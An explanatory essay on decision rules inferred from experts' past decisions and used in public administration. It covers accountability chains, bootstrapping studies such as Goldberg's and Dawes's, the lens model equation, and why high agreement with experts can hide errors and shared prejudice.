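# Trust in AI-inferred policy rules and responsibility for machine-made public decisions

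## Inferred policy rules and the chain of public decision-making

An inferred rule is a decision rule that analysts obtain by fitting a statistical model to experts' past decisions. It may be a one-page list of conditions that anyone can read, or it may exist only as thousands of numbers inside a trained model. Both kinds are attractive because they usually give the answer that the experts would have given in a new case. A government with such a rule has a motive to use it to decide cases, because a computer can clear a backlog in an afternoon. Whether the rule's agreement with the experts justifies using it this way is a question partly about statistics and partly about democracy, since the experts are often public officials, who received their power to decide from somebody else and must answer for how they use it.

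Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada already uses inferred rules in a limited way. When visitors apply for a visitor record so they can stay longer, a computer tool approves the eligibility part of routine applications. According to the department's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, officers wrote some of the tool's rules, and machine learning (software that finds patterns in data) generated others from earlier files. The tool never refuses anyone. An officer still runs the security checks, makes the final decision and can overturn the tool's finding on eligibility. When the department reviews its tools, it checks whether their results are consistent with those of applications that people review in full.

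### Two kinds of public decision

Public bodies set general policies, as when a central bank fixes an interest rate or a ministry draws up the scale by which it funds care homes. They also apply policies to individuals, as when an office grants or refuses a benefit claim. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr named the automated forms of both in their 2017 Regulatory Review essay, *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*. "Adjudicating by algorithm" covers decisions about individuals, such as those on benefit claims and licences. In "regulating by robot", an algorithm chooses, from many possible rules, the one that an agency then puts into law.

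The two kinds of decision provide very different numbers of examples to learn from. A benefits office may decide thousands of similar claims in a year. A committee that sets interest rates meets perhaps eight times, each time under different economic conditions, and each decision changes the economy it will face at its next meeting. The ways to complain also differ. A refused claimant can ask for reasons and appeal, but someone who dislikes a funding scale usually has to take it up with a politician.

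Automation blurs the line between deciding a case and making policy. A ministry that adopts a rule for refusing claims makes policy, even if its staff would not call it that, because it decides all those claims in advance, whereas an officer who refuses a claim decides only one case. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift in ordinary benefits software, where discretion (the room that the law leaves a decision-maker to choose between lawful answers) moves from the individual official into the code.

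### How a rule is inferred

Suppose a branch of a national benefits ministry pays hardship grants to households that have fallen behind with the rent. The statute allows a grant when a household is "in serious need" and leaves the officers to judge what that means. They have decided 10,000 claims over several years, and the ministry wants a rule for deciding claims as they do.

Its analysts first turn every file into a row of a table. Most columns hold recorded features, such as income, rent, savings and months of arrears. The last column, the label, holds what the officer decided. Anything that officers noticed and never wrote down drops out at this point. The analysts then set 2,000 rows aside and work with the other 8,000. They choose a form for the rule, for instance a decision tree, which sorts claims through a series of yes-or-no questions. They also choose a loss function, which measures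 how far the rule's answers lie from the officers' answers. Fitting is a search for the rule with the lowest average loss. If $x_i$ stands for the features of claim $i$, $d_i$ for the officer's decision and $L$ for the loss, the analysts look for the rule $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{8000}\sum_{i=1}^{8000} L\big(f(x_i),\, d_i\big).$$

Engineers who train robots from human demonstrations call this method behaviour cloning, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes much the same steps. The officers' decisions are the only standard in the formula, which has no term for need, the statute or what happened to the family.

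The next step is to test the rule on the 2,000 spare claims, which played no part in the fitting. A flexible enough rule could memorise the first 8,000 claims, so its results on those can't show whether it has picked up a pattern. Suppose it matches the officers' decision in 1,840 of the 2,000 spare claims. Its expert agreement, the share of cases in which a rule gives the same decision as the experts, is then 92%.

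That figure means little without a baseline and a maximum possible score. If the officers granted 70% of all claims, a rule that grants everything would score about 70%. The maximum is usually below 100%. If a hundred families look identical in the table, and the officers granted sixty of their claims and refused forty, any fixed rule must treat all hundred alike and can match at most sixty decisions.

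Applying the rule to such a group changes practice, even though the rule came from practice. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson and colleagues (2025) used medical records, including those of 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. In the simplest version of their method, a decision tree sorts similar patients into groups, and each group gets the treatment that clinicians chose for it most often. They see this as a way to standardise common practice and use the collective expertise of many clinicians. The same step in the benefits office would give a grant to all hundred families, forty more than the officers did. That may be fairer, since similar cases would get the same decision, but it may also remove distinctions that the officers drew for good reasons and that the table does not record.

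### Rules from decisions, outcomes and statutes

The ministry could instead have a programmer read the statute and the guidance and write the conditions by hand, such as refusing if savings exceed a stated sum and otherwise comparing rent with income. Rystrøm and colleagues class the benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California as hand-coded systems, and trace their typical failures to rules coded incorrectly or to policy that the software distorted. Such errors can be found by checking the rules against the text of the law. But even a correctly coded rule can do harm. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that a rule declining benefits after six months of continuous unemployment looks neutral but may discriminate against women on maternity leave. A phrase like "serious need" is also too vague to code easily, which is why the officers' past decisions are such a tempting source for a rule.

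The analysts could instead fit the rule to outcomes. The label column would then record, for example, whether the household lost its home within a year, and the analysts would estimate how likely that is with and without a grant. A rule judged by outcomes can do better than the officers, whereas a rule judged by its agreement with them can at best match them. But somebody has to decide to count evictions rather than debt or the children's health. The records also show only what followed the decision each family received, not what would have followed the other decision.

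How analysts fit a rule and how they check it are separate choices. In an outcome test, analysts compare a rule with what happened after the decision, and they can do this even if they fitted the rule only to officers' decisions. Matsson and colleagues used both decisions and outcomes to build their policies. For each group of patients, they took the few treatments that clinicians used most and chose the one with the best average outcome. They estimate that policies built this way do better on average than current practice in arthritis and sepsis, but they do not guarantee it. The estimate assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the result.

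Inferred rules also differ in whether people can read them. Rystrøm and colleagues separate "glass-box" systems, whose learned logic experts can inspect, from "black-box" systems, whose logic even experts cannot follow. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families for the risk of child abuse or neglect with a formula fitted to past welfare records, and auditors can look up how much each factor counts. Amazon abandoned a recruitment system, trained on ten years of CVs, that marked down applications mentioning women's colleges, and no single line of the system contained the fault. The Canadian department describes all its rules for applications as readable if-then rules, including those produced by machine learning, but it keeps them secret from applicants to prevent fraud.

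### The chain of delegation

In a parliamentary democracy, the officers in the example get their power to hand out public money through a chain of delegation, in which authority passes from voters to legislators, ministers and officials. Strøm, Müller and Bergman (2003), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, followed this chain through 17 West European countries in four stages: from voters to their representatives, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, from the cabinet to individual ministers, and from ministers to civil servants. For the hardship grant, voters elect a parliament, which passes the statute and keeps a government in office. The cabinet puts one minister in charge of benefits. She issues guidance, and an officer decides whether a family gets the grant.

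Accountability, the duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences, runs the other way. The officer answers to managers, who answer to the minister. The minister answers to parliament, whose members face the voters at the next election. The UK Government's *Ministerial Code*, updated in October 2025, gives ministers a duty to account to Parliament for the "policies, decisions and actions of their departments and agencies", so they must answer even for decisions on files they have never opened.

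In practice, the chain of public decision-making is more complicated. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, British ministers do not manage civil servants directly and have limited power to dismiss them, and the permanent secretaries who head departments report directly to Parliament on spending and efficiency. A claimant may also be able to bypass the chain by going to a tribunal or a court.

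The officer could use the ministry's rule as a tool, like a calculator or a table of local rents, in which case this chain still ends with a person who can give reasons for the decision. The rule could also replace the officer. The chain would then end with something that a manager can switch off or alter but cannot reprimand or dismiss.

### Responsibility, trust and reliance

Suppose the rule refuses a family that plainly qualified, and the family loses its home. The question of who is responsible then has several meanings, which *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates using a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Causal responsibility belongs to anything that caused the harm, and here the rule, the analysts and a mistyped income may all have been causes. Moral responsibility belongs to those to whom the harm can be morally attributed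 or who deserve blame for it. Legal responsibility belongs to anyone liable to a legal sanction, such as an order to pay compensation. Political responsibility, which comes from constitutional practice and not from Hart's list, belongs to the office-holder who must explain the failure to parliament and may lose office over it, even without personal fault.

According to Porter and colleagues, an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, because no legal system recognises it as a person and it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. The law does treat institutions as persons, and Porter and colleagues accept them as moral agents in a weak sense that reduces to the agency of their members, so the ministry can bear responsibility that its inferred rule cannot.

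"Trust" is also hard to define. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes a long dispute over what that is. Annette Baier proposed telling trust from mere reliance by whether a failure can betray us or only disappoint us. Someone whose alarm clock breaks has reason to be annoyed but not to feel betrayed. Some theorists don't make this distinction and count any low-risk reliance on a person as trust.

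By Baier's test, we can rely on an inferred rule but not trust it. Any trust goes to the analysts who report the 92% and the ministry that promises to look into complaints. The difference affects how much checking is appropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, past a certain point, the more we monitor and constrain a person, the less we can be said to trust them. But testing an inferred rule every week does not conflict with relying on it.

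### Three views of the match

One view is that a rule can be relied on if thorough testing shows that it closely matches officers' decisions. On this view, the public already accepts those decisions, and the rule reproduces them faster and without variation between officers. Coglianese and Lehr (2017) expect machine learning to improve accuracy, reduce human bias and make government more efficient, provided that officials use it sensibly and keep ways to engage with the public empathically. Supporters can also draw on psychological research into models of the expert, which are statistical models that predict an expert's judgements from the information the expert used.

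Others distrust the match between the rule and the officers' decisions, because it shows only that the rule resembles the officers, mistakes included, on the sort of case they have already seen. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out conditions under which a copy is guaranteed to perform as well as the expert. The guarantee lapses when the expert acted on something that the copy lacks and that also affected the result, such as learning in an interview that a landlord was about to evict. Critics also worry about unfamiliar cases. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) notes that in a sequence of decisions a copy's errors can compound as it reaches situations absent from its training data. People who hold this view want the rule's outcomes tested before anyone relies on it. Some would refuse the machine even after a good result,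 because they think a public decision needs a person behind it.

A middle view is that the rule should advise and an official should decide. Canada's immigration department describes its visa system in roughly these terms, but critics doubt that the official contributes much. Das, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the department's own impact assessment with thousands of online posts by applicants. According to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, they found that applicants were using guesswork to piece together what had happened to their files. An immigration lawyer in the same article cites internal figures that suggest officers spend under two minutes on each temporary residence application, and argues that a high-risk flag leads them to look for reasons to refuse. The department responds that its tools work under human oversight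 and do not make or alter decisions.

People disagree about what 92% agreement shows about the quality of a decision, and whether it still shows this after rents double or the law changes. They also disagree about whether authority delegated by voters can be passed on to a system that cannot answer for itself, and whether anyone else meets the conditions for answering when that delegation goes wrong. The middle view depends largely on whether an official with two minutes per file really decides. Voters could decide the matter directly in a referendum, but it is far from obvious that their approval would supply what the chain lacks.

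## The case for relying on a rule that has matched the experts

When a rule matches a ministry's officers in 92% of cases, people who would rely on it argue that the officers, rather than the rule, may have been wrong in many of the other 8%. There is good evidence for taking this possibility seriously. Since the early 1960s, psychologists have been building models of experts and comparing both the model and the expert with the truth. The models have usually been slightly more accurate, although the psychologists fitted them only to the experts' own judgements.

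### Twenty-nine psychologists and their models

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested the idea on a task that should have favoured the experts. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each profile consisted of 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis, in which a person loses contact with reality, or neurosis, in which a person is disturbed but keeps that contact. Meehl had 29 clinical psychologists rate every profile, from the scores alone, on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Clinicians believed that the signs of psychosis lay in the pattern of the scores, so a formula that only added the scores up should miss them.

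Goldberg fitted a linear regression to each psychologist's ratings. The resulting model multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The fitting procedure picks the weights that bring these totals as close as possible to the psychologist's ratings. Goldberg used the diagnoses only afterwards, to measure how well the ratings and the model's totals each correlated with them, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.28 for the typical psychologist and 0.31 for the typical model. Although this gain was small, the model was more accurate than the psychologist it came from in 86% of the pairs, and in no pair was the psychologist more accurate by a sizeable margin.

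A government wants a rule for claims that nobody has decided yet, so it matters that the result held on new cases. When Goldberg built the models on a seventh of the profiles and tested them on the rest, the models still won 79% of the comparisons. When he built them on only a tenth of the profiles (86 cases), they won 72%.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a score of 0.35, better than a model of a typical psychologist. A model of the average did no better, at 0.33, apparently because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. Only one officer reads a benefits claimant's file, but a rule fitted to the decisions of a whole office could give every family something close to the judgement of a panel, at less than the cost of one reader. This is perhaps the most attractive form of the proposal.

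Goldberg recommended copying experts only where nobody has usable records of outcomes. Where such records exist, a formula fitted to them should do better. In his data, one that simply added three of the scores and subtracted two others did do better, reaching 0.44.

### Why a copy can beat its original

Goldberg explained the result by saying that experts apply their own policy inconsistently. Boredom, tiredness, illness and distraction lead a psychologist to rate the same profile differently on different days, and this random variation can only make the ratings less accurate. A weighted sum of the test scores removes the variation because it always gives the same profile the same rating. But it also loses any insight of the psychologist's that adding up scores cannot express, so it is more accurate than the psychologist when the error it removes outweighs the insight it loses.

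The lens model equation puts numbers on this balance. Hammond, Hursch and Todd published it in 1964, and Tucker recast it in the same year in the form that Goldberg used. Its name comes from the idea that experts see the truth only through recorded facts, called cues, as if through a lens:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The terms are all correlations:

- $r_a$ is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between the expert's judgements and the true outcomes.
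- $R_e$ is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts them.
- $R_s$ is the expert's consistency, the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts those judgements. This second weighted sum is the model of the expert.
- $G$ is the quality of the expert's weighting, the correlation between the two weighted sums.
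- $C$ is the expert's extra insight, the correlation between the part of the judgements that the model of the expert fails to predict and the part of the outcomes that the best weighted sum fails to predict.

The model of the expert is perfectly consistent and has no extra insight, so its accuracy is simply $G R_e$.

Suppose an officer rates how likely each household is to lose its home within a year. The file predicts this well ($R_e = 0.8$), and the officer gives the facts roughly the right weights ($G = 0.9$) but applies those weights unevenly ($R_s = 0.7$). The model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. For the officer, the first term of the equation is 0.72 × 0.7, or about 0.50. The two square roots multiply to about 0.43, so the second term adds 0.43 times $C$. If she has no extra insight ($C = 0$), her accuracy is 0.50, far below that of her own model. If $C$ is 0.4, her accuracy is 0.68,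 still below the model's. If $C$ is 0.6, it is 0.76, which is above the model's. She matches the model when $C$ is just over 0.50.

As long as her weighting has some validity, then, the officer can outperform the model only if she knows something true that it leaves out. She might see that a small debt matters a great deal when the landlord is also a relative, or notice something in an interview that nobody enters in the table. This knowledge must also improve her decisions more than her inconsistency harms them.

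Goldberg's psychologists fell short of that threshold, even though it was low. Across the whole set of profiles, the average values were 0.46 for $R_e$, 0.77 for $R_s$, 0.68 for $G$ and 0.08 for $C$. With the other values unchanged, a $C$ of about 0.13 would have been enough to match the models. The psychologists believed they were reading subtle patterns, and the positive $C$ suggests that they did read some, but they gained less accuracy from those patterns than they would have gained from judging consistently.

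The same reasoning applies to the 92%. As an expert's consistency approaches 1, the difference between expert and model shrinks to zero, so a rule can improve on the officers only in cases where it disagrees with them. Some disagreement is also unavoidable. If an officer departs at random from her own policy in 6% of yes-or-no decisions, she will repeat her earlier decision on only about 89% of files she sees again, and even a perfect copy of her policy would match her on just 94%. In a study by Libby (1976), bank loan officers predicting which companies would go bankrupt gave the same answer to repeated cases 89% of the time. If the hardship officers are no more consistent than that, a rule that agrees with them 92% of the time has captured nearly as much of their policy as any rule could. The ministry can easily check their consistency by mixing old files in with new ones.

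### Admissions committees and factory managers

*Judgmental Bootstrapping*, a research review by Armstrong (2001), describes a model of the committee that chose doctoral students for the University of Oregon's psychology department. The committee sorted applicants into six categories, from immediate rejection to the offer of a fellowship. Robyn Dawes fitted the model to the committee's decisions on 384 applicants, using measures such as test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of the applicant's previous college. The model's predictions correlated 0.78 with the decisions. The committee had admitted nobody whom the model placed in the bottom 55%, so it could have left more than half of the files unread without losing any student it admitted.

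The model also predicted success slightly better than the committee. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, compared both with the ratings that teachers gave the students some years later. The correlation with those ratings was 0.19 for the committee's judgements and 0.25 for the model's. Both correlations are weak, and only admitted students could receive a rating. Armstrong, who describes a follow-up of only 19 students, puts the model's correlation at roughly twice the committee's.

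Dawes at first explained the result much as Goldberg did, saying that the model captured the experts' sound principles without their inconsistency in applying them. In 1972 he took this back, saying "I was wrong". He had begun to wonder whether the experts' weights mattered at all, and asked an assistant to generate random weights, keeping only the direction of each factor, so that better grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. The assistant built 10,000 such formulas for each set of data. Dawes also tried giving every factor the same weight. The table shows the average correlations with the true outcome. For the last row, participants judged the "worth" of drawn ellipses, which the experimenters had computed from each ellipse's size, shape and shade.

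| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Formula fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judges at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon doctoral admissions | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
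| Worth of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights beat the models of the judges in three of the five rows and came close in a fourth. Equal weights beat the models in all five. Dawes's explanation is that the exact weights matter surprisingly little. Suppose the ideal formula gives the first and third of four factors twice the weight of the second and fourth, and an analyst reverses the weights. If the factors are unrelated, the scores from the two formulas still correlate 0.80. If the factors are positively correlated, as test scores and grades are, the correlation between the two sets of scores is even higher.

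This finding suggests that officials would often do better to apply almost any sensible formula consistently than to judge each file afresh. But it weakens the case for matching the experts, because an equal-weights formula predicted better than the formulas that reproduced the experts' weighting. On this evidence, the experts' real contribution was knowing which facts to consider and whether each should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes did not entirely reject the idea that the experts' weights matter, and wrote only that they "may" add nothing.

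Factory managers are a closer parallel to public officials because they choose actions as well as make predictions. According to Armstrong, Bowman (1963) studied managers' decisions about production and staffing at an ice cream, a chocolate, a candy and a paint company. He fitted a regression to their past decisions and found that following it would have improved on those decisions at three of the four companies. Kunreuther (1969) built a two-variable rule for an electronics firm, partly by questioning the managers directly, and calculated that it would have let the firm hold 25% less stock while giving better service. Moskowitz (1974) gave 86 managers a simulated production problem, and none of them did better than the model of their own decisions. All three researchers could judge decisions by results that matter to a company, such as cost, stock and service.

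### How large the gain is and when to expect it

The lens model equation also gives the general condition for success. The model beats the expert whenever

$$G R_e (1-R_s) > C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The left side is the accuracy the expert loses through unevenness, and the right side is the accuracy gained through extra insight. Camerer's *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) combined this kind of analysis with results from many studies to find out how often the condition holds. It concluded that bootstrapping (replacing experts with models of themselves) will improve judgements "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions".

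Armstrong gives more practical conditions. The problem should be complex enough for people to make mistakes, but not so complex that nobody can list the relevant facts. The experts' beliefs about those facts should be broadly right. The method helps most when the alternative is a single inexperienced person, and less when it is a well-organised group. In the 11 studies that he reviewed, the model was more accurate than the expert in eight, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Small choices by the analyst can change the results of such comparisons. Libby, for instance, at first concluded that his loan officers did better than their models. Goldberg found that a few extreme values had distorted the financial figures. After he rescaled them, the share of comparisons in which the model did better rose from 23% to 72%.

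Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks and 1,110 models. They left out studies that gave the judges feedback on their accuracy, since people in real jobs seldom get it. The model did better than the judge in 42 of the 52 tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices, mostly students, and 0.03 for experts (95% confidence interval -0.07 to 0.10), so models of experts may on average be no better than the experts.

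Kaufmann and Wittmann think that these figures are too low. When they used a somewhat smaller set of tasks and corrected for measurement error and similar flaws, the average gain rose to 0.23 and experts benefited more than novices. They warn that the corrected and uncorrected results are not directly comparable. The uncorrected figures are the safer guide for a ministry, whose officers are experts. Those figures support the modest claim that replacing experts with models of their judgments rarely reduces accuracy much and often improves it a little. This may be enough for a supporter of inferred rules, since a rule that only matches the officers' accuracy is still far quicker.

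Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found the effect in *Improving out-of-population prediction*. They asked 1,440 Americans recruited online to estimate the average high temperature of three cities for each month of the year. One city was in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates and measured the curve's error. The curve cut the average error by 0.75 degrees Fahrenheit, from about 16 degrees, for people who worked unaided. It cut the error by 0.63 degrees, from about 13, for people who could first look up the temperatures of an American city of their choice. The gain was largest for the southern cities, with no clear gain for the American ones. Averaging the estimates for neighbouring months had a similar effect, which fits Dawes's view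 that the details of the formula matter little. However, the participants were not experts, and the curves were simple regressions.

A government today might train a far more flexible model on many more facts. Such a model can learn combinations of facts that a weighted sum misses, so it would copy some of the officers' extra insight. But it can also learn habits that have nothing to do with need. If officers refuse more claims on Friday afternoons and the table records the time of each decision, the model can learn to refuse on Friday afternoons. Dawes noted in his original explanation that a model filters out an expert's lapses only if they are unrelated to the facts it uses. That condition is harder to meet when the table has more columns.

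### When people disagree about what counts as success

Kaufmann and Wittmann also sorted the tasks by how researchers had decided what the right answer was. The average gain was 0.08 for tasks with an objective criterion, such as a share price or the day's temperature, 0.07 for tasks where the criterion was a test score, and 0.03 for tasks where it was somebody's opinion. This order surprised them, because people should learn faster, and so leave less room for improvement, when they can check their judgments against facts. Only four tasks had a subjective criterion, and the confidence interval for those ran from -0.19 to 0.25. In one of the four, 40 family doctors decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and they did better than their models when judged against the opinion of an expert on the guidelines.

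Many public decisions are more like the doctors' task than a weather forecast. The ministry could judge its hardship grants by evictions, debt or the children's health. Each measure gives different values for $R_e$, $G$ and $C$, so a model could do better than the officers on one measure and worse on another.

Something like this happened in the one study in Armstrong's review where the model did worse than the experts. Interviewers for the Israeli army had rated conscripts on their chances of success, and the researchers checked those ratings against later offences such as desertion. The model's correlation was slightly lower than the interviewers', at 0.216 against 0.230. Armstrong points out that the interviewers favoured conscripts who seemed independent, and that nobody would expect independence to prevent disciplinary trouble. The model applied this preference more consistently than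 the interviewers had. But independence may well make a better soldier in other respects, in which case the preference was reasonable and later offences were a poor measure of success.

Supporters of inferred rules have a good reply to the objection that people disagree about what counts as need. Random variation between officers, or between one officer's mornings and afternoons, doesn't serve anyone's idea of need, so someone who cares most about evictions and someone who cares most about children can both want it removed. If the officers' weighting has some validity by each person's measure, and the officers have little insight beyond that weighting by either measure, the rule will improve on the officers' decisions by both. Camerer even said that one can use the method "blindly" where information about the criterion is "missing or vague".

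The reply works better for missing criteria than for disputed ones. If everyone agrees that grants should prevent homelessness but nobody has tracked the families, the officers still have some level of accuracy, and the equation applies even though nobody can fill in the numbers. If people disagree about the purpose of the grant, they are partly disagreeing about the weights, and an analyst who copies the officers' weights adopts the officers' answer. Applying those weights more consistently will not satisfy someone who thinks the office has always given too little weight to children. The evidence therefore supports inferred rules more strongly in areas such as fraud detection or demand forecasting, where people broadly agree on what a mistake is, than in decisions that divide money between competing needs.

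### The moral case

Besides accuracy, a fixed rule offers consistency. A family whose grant depends on which officer opened the file, or on how tired he was, has a complaint even if the office's decisions are good on average. A fixed rule removes that complaint, but the gain in fairness is worth less if the policy itself is unjust. Armstrong gives an example from academic publishing. Experiments have found that reviewers are biased against surprising new findings, so researchers with such findings should hope that the reviewers are inconsistent, because a lapse is their best chance of being published. A rule that applied the same bias every time would remove that chance, as it would for a group of claimants whom all the officers underrate.

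Speed matters morally too, since a family in arrears can lose its home while it waits. Armstrong describes a hospital where 12 physicians each read 200 internship applications, spending about eight minutes on each one, and then met for two full days. This took about 64 working days of physicians' time, and he estimates that a clerk could have entered the data for a model in less than one day. Goldberg argued that experts would have to be substantially more accurate than their models to justify the cost of keeping them on such work. In a benefits office, the ministry could use the hours saved for home visits or for claims the rule handles badly.

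A written rule also makes a policy visible. An official may not know how much weight he gives to a fact, and his superiors can't tell from individual decisions. Fitting a model to his decisions reveals the weights. In 1917 Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn for their likely yield, and a model of their ratings showed that they gave too much weight to the length of the ear. Werner and colleagues (1984) studied 15 psychiatrists who predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Armstrong reports that the psychiatrists treated suspiciousness as a warning sign. It had a correlation of 0.49 with their predictions but -0.03 with actual assaults. A health authority could correct an error like that by changing one line of a rule, whereas retraining the psychiatrists might take years.

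This argument holds only for rules that people can read and are allowed to see, unlike those of Canada's immigration department. It is also limited because the weights describe the rule and not necessarily the expert's thinking. Dawes called linear models "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit the data so easily that a good fit is weak evidence of how the person was thinking. By inspecting the rule, a claimant can still learn how the ministry will decide from now on, which is probably what she most needs to know.

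Some supporters of machine advice go further and argue that a government would have a duty to use it. They start from the idea that people who hold power over others must make the best decisions they reasonably can, because citizens can lose their homes, liberty or lives through bad ones. This duty covers the choice of method as well as effort, since an official can try hard with a poor method. So if a system were demonstrably better than unaided officials, and affordable, officials would need a strong reason not to consult it. In its careful form, the argument requires officials to consult the system, not to obey it, and applies only to a system that is ethically sound as well as accurate. Until such a system exists, officials may experiment but have no obligation to do so.

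Critics object that political decisions seldom have an agreed best outcome, so nobody could prove the system better. One answer is that the system need only be better than a small group of officials, and that where people cannot tell which decision was better, they cannot easily show that the system did harm. That may be true, but a duty to consult the system depends on proof that it is superior, and there is no such proof if nobody can tell which decisions are better. Expert agreement cannot provide it, since even a perfect match would show only that the system was as good as the experts. To show that it was obliged to consult its rule, a ministry would need an outcome test, and before that some agreement about which outcome to test for.

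## Why agreement with experts may not be enough

Goldberg could check his models against each patient's diagnosis, but a ministry that reports 92% agreement with experts has not checked whether its rule reaches the right decisions. Sceptics argue that such a rule can agree closely with experts and still fail the people whose claims it is used to decide.

### Failures that a high score can hide

Suppose officers refuse 100 of 1,000 claims, and a rule refuses 50 of those 100 and grants all the other claims. The rule agrees with the officers on 950 claims, or 95%, yet it misses half the refusals. A rule that granted every claim would still agree with them on 90%.

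Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It takes away the agreement that two decision-makers would reach by chance if each kept their own refusal rate but picked the claims to refuse at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The officers refuse 10% of claims and the rule refuses 5%. By chance, both would refuse 0.5% of claims and both would grant 85.5%, so $p_e$ is 0.86. Kappa is then 0.09 divided by 0.14, or about 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the rule that grants every claim.

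But kappa doesn't show whether a rule's errors are wrongful refusals or wrongful grants. A second rule that refused all 100 claims the officers refused, plus 50 that they granted, would also agree with them 95% of the time. Its kappa would be higher, at 0.77, although it would turn away 50 families whom the officers would have helped. A ministry that cares about wrongful refusals has to count those refusals separately.

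Whether 0.64 is a good score depends on how well the officers agree with each other. If two officers read the same 1,000 files and each refuses 100, but they agree on only 60 of those refusals, their kappa is 0.56. The rule then agrees with an officer more closely than her colleague does, and its supporters can fairly ask why it should have to do better. If the officers agree on 90 refusals, their kappa is 0.89, well above the rule's score.

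In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed this order of testing at Forum AI, a company that builds automated evaluators. Before testing their system, they had two experts independently classify the sources that chatbots cited in answers about the news. The experts' agreement on the type of source was 0.83 by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. Their agreement on whether a government controlled the outlet was 0.93 in one batch and 0.69 in another, where government-controlled outlets were rare and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.83. Refusals may also be rare in a benefits office, so a random sample of files can leave the officers' agreement with each other uncertain.

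A rule can also pass this comparison and still be too lenient. *EJAI* (2026), a study of an AI system for discussing the environmental effects of data centres, used language models to check whether the system's evidence supported its claims. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with the human raters 90.0% of the time, slightly more than the raters agreed with each other (88.6%). But it marked only 3.8% of the claims as unsupported, whereas the raters marked 9.5%. The newer GPT-6 Astra marked 13.5% and agreed with the raters less often (85.1%). The sample was only 185 claims, but it shows how a lenient checker can score well when most of the claims it checks are sound.

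In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) found a similar problem when they had four language models predict every case argued in a US Supreme Court term. Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices came from the justices' usual ideological alignment, not from analysis of the case. The models predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court later decided on narrow technical grounds.

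### How much a clean record shows

Suppose the ministry draws 300 claims at random and the rule agrees with the officers on all of them. If the rule's true rate of disagreement is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on disagreement is about 1%. In a year with 100,000 claims, the rule could still disagree with the officers on about 1,000.

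Supporters can answer that more testing would take little effort, because the ministry already has thousands of decided files. The bound shrinks in proportion to the number of cases without a disagreement, so 3,000 such cases would bring it down to about 100 claims in 100,000. This is a good answer for ordinary claims, but the bound applies only to the kinds of claim that the ministry sampled. If six of the 300 claimants were fleeing a violent partner, agreement on those six is compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 39% for people in their position. The sample provides no evidence about kinds of claim it did not contain, or about claims made after rents or the law have changed.

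The bound also limits disagreement and not error. If the officers were wrong about 15 of the 300 claims, so was the rule.

### Shared mistakes and prejudice

A model of the expert filters out random lapses, but it repeats any mistake that all the officers make. Suppose officers wrongly refuse 30 in every 1,000 claims because they are prejudiced against people who have been in prison. A rule that decided those claims correctly, and otherwise matched the officers, would agree with them three percentage points less often than a rule that copied the prejudice, so picking the rule with the highest agreement would mean picking the prejudiced one.

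Such mistakes can last a long time. Goldfarb and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, which concluded that expert intuition is reliable when the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has practiced for a long time with feedback. An officer who refuses a grant may never hear what happened to the family, so she has little chance to discover that she and her colleagues are wrong.

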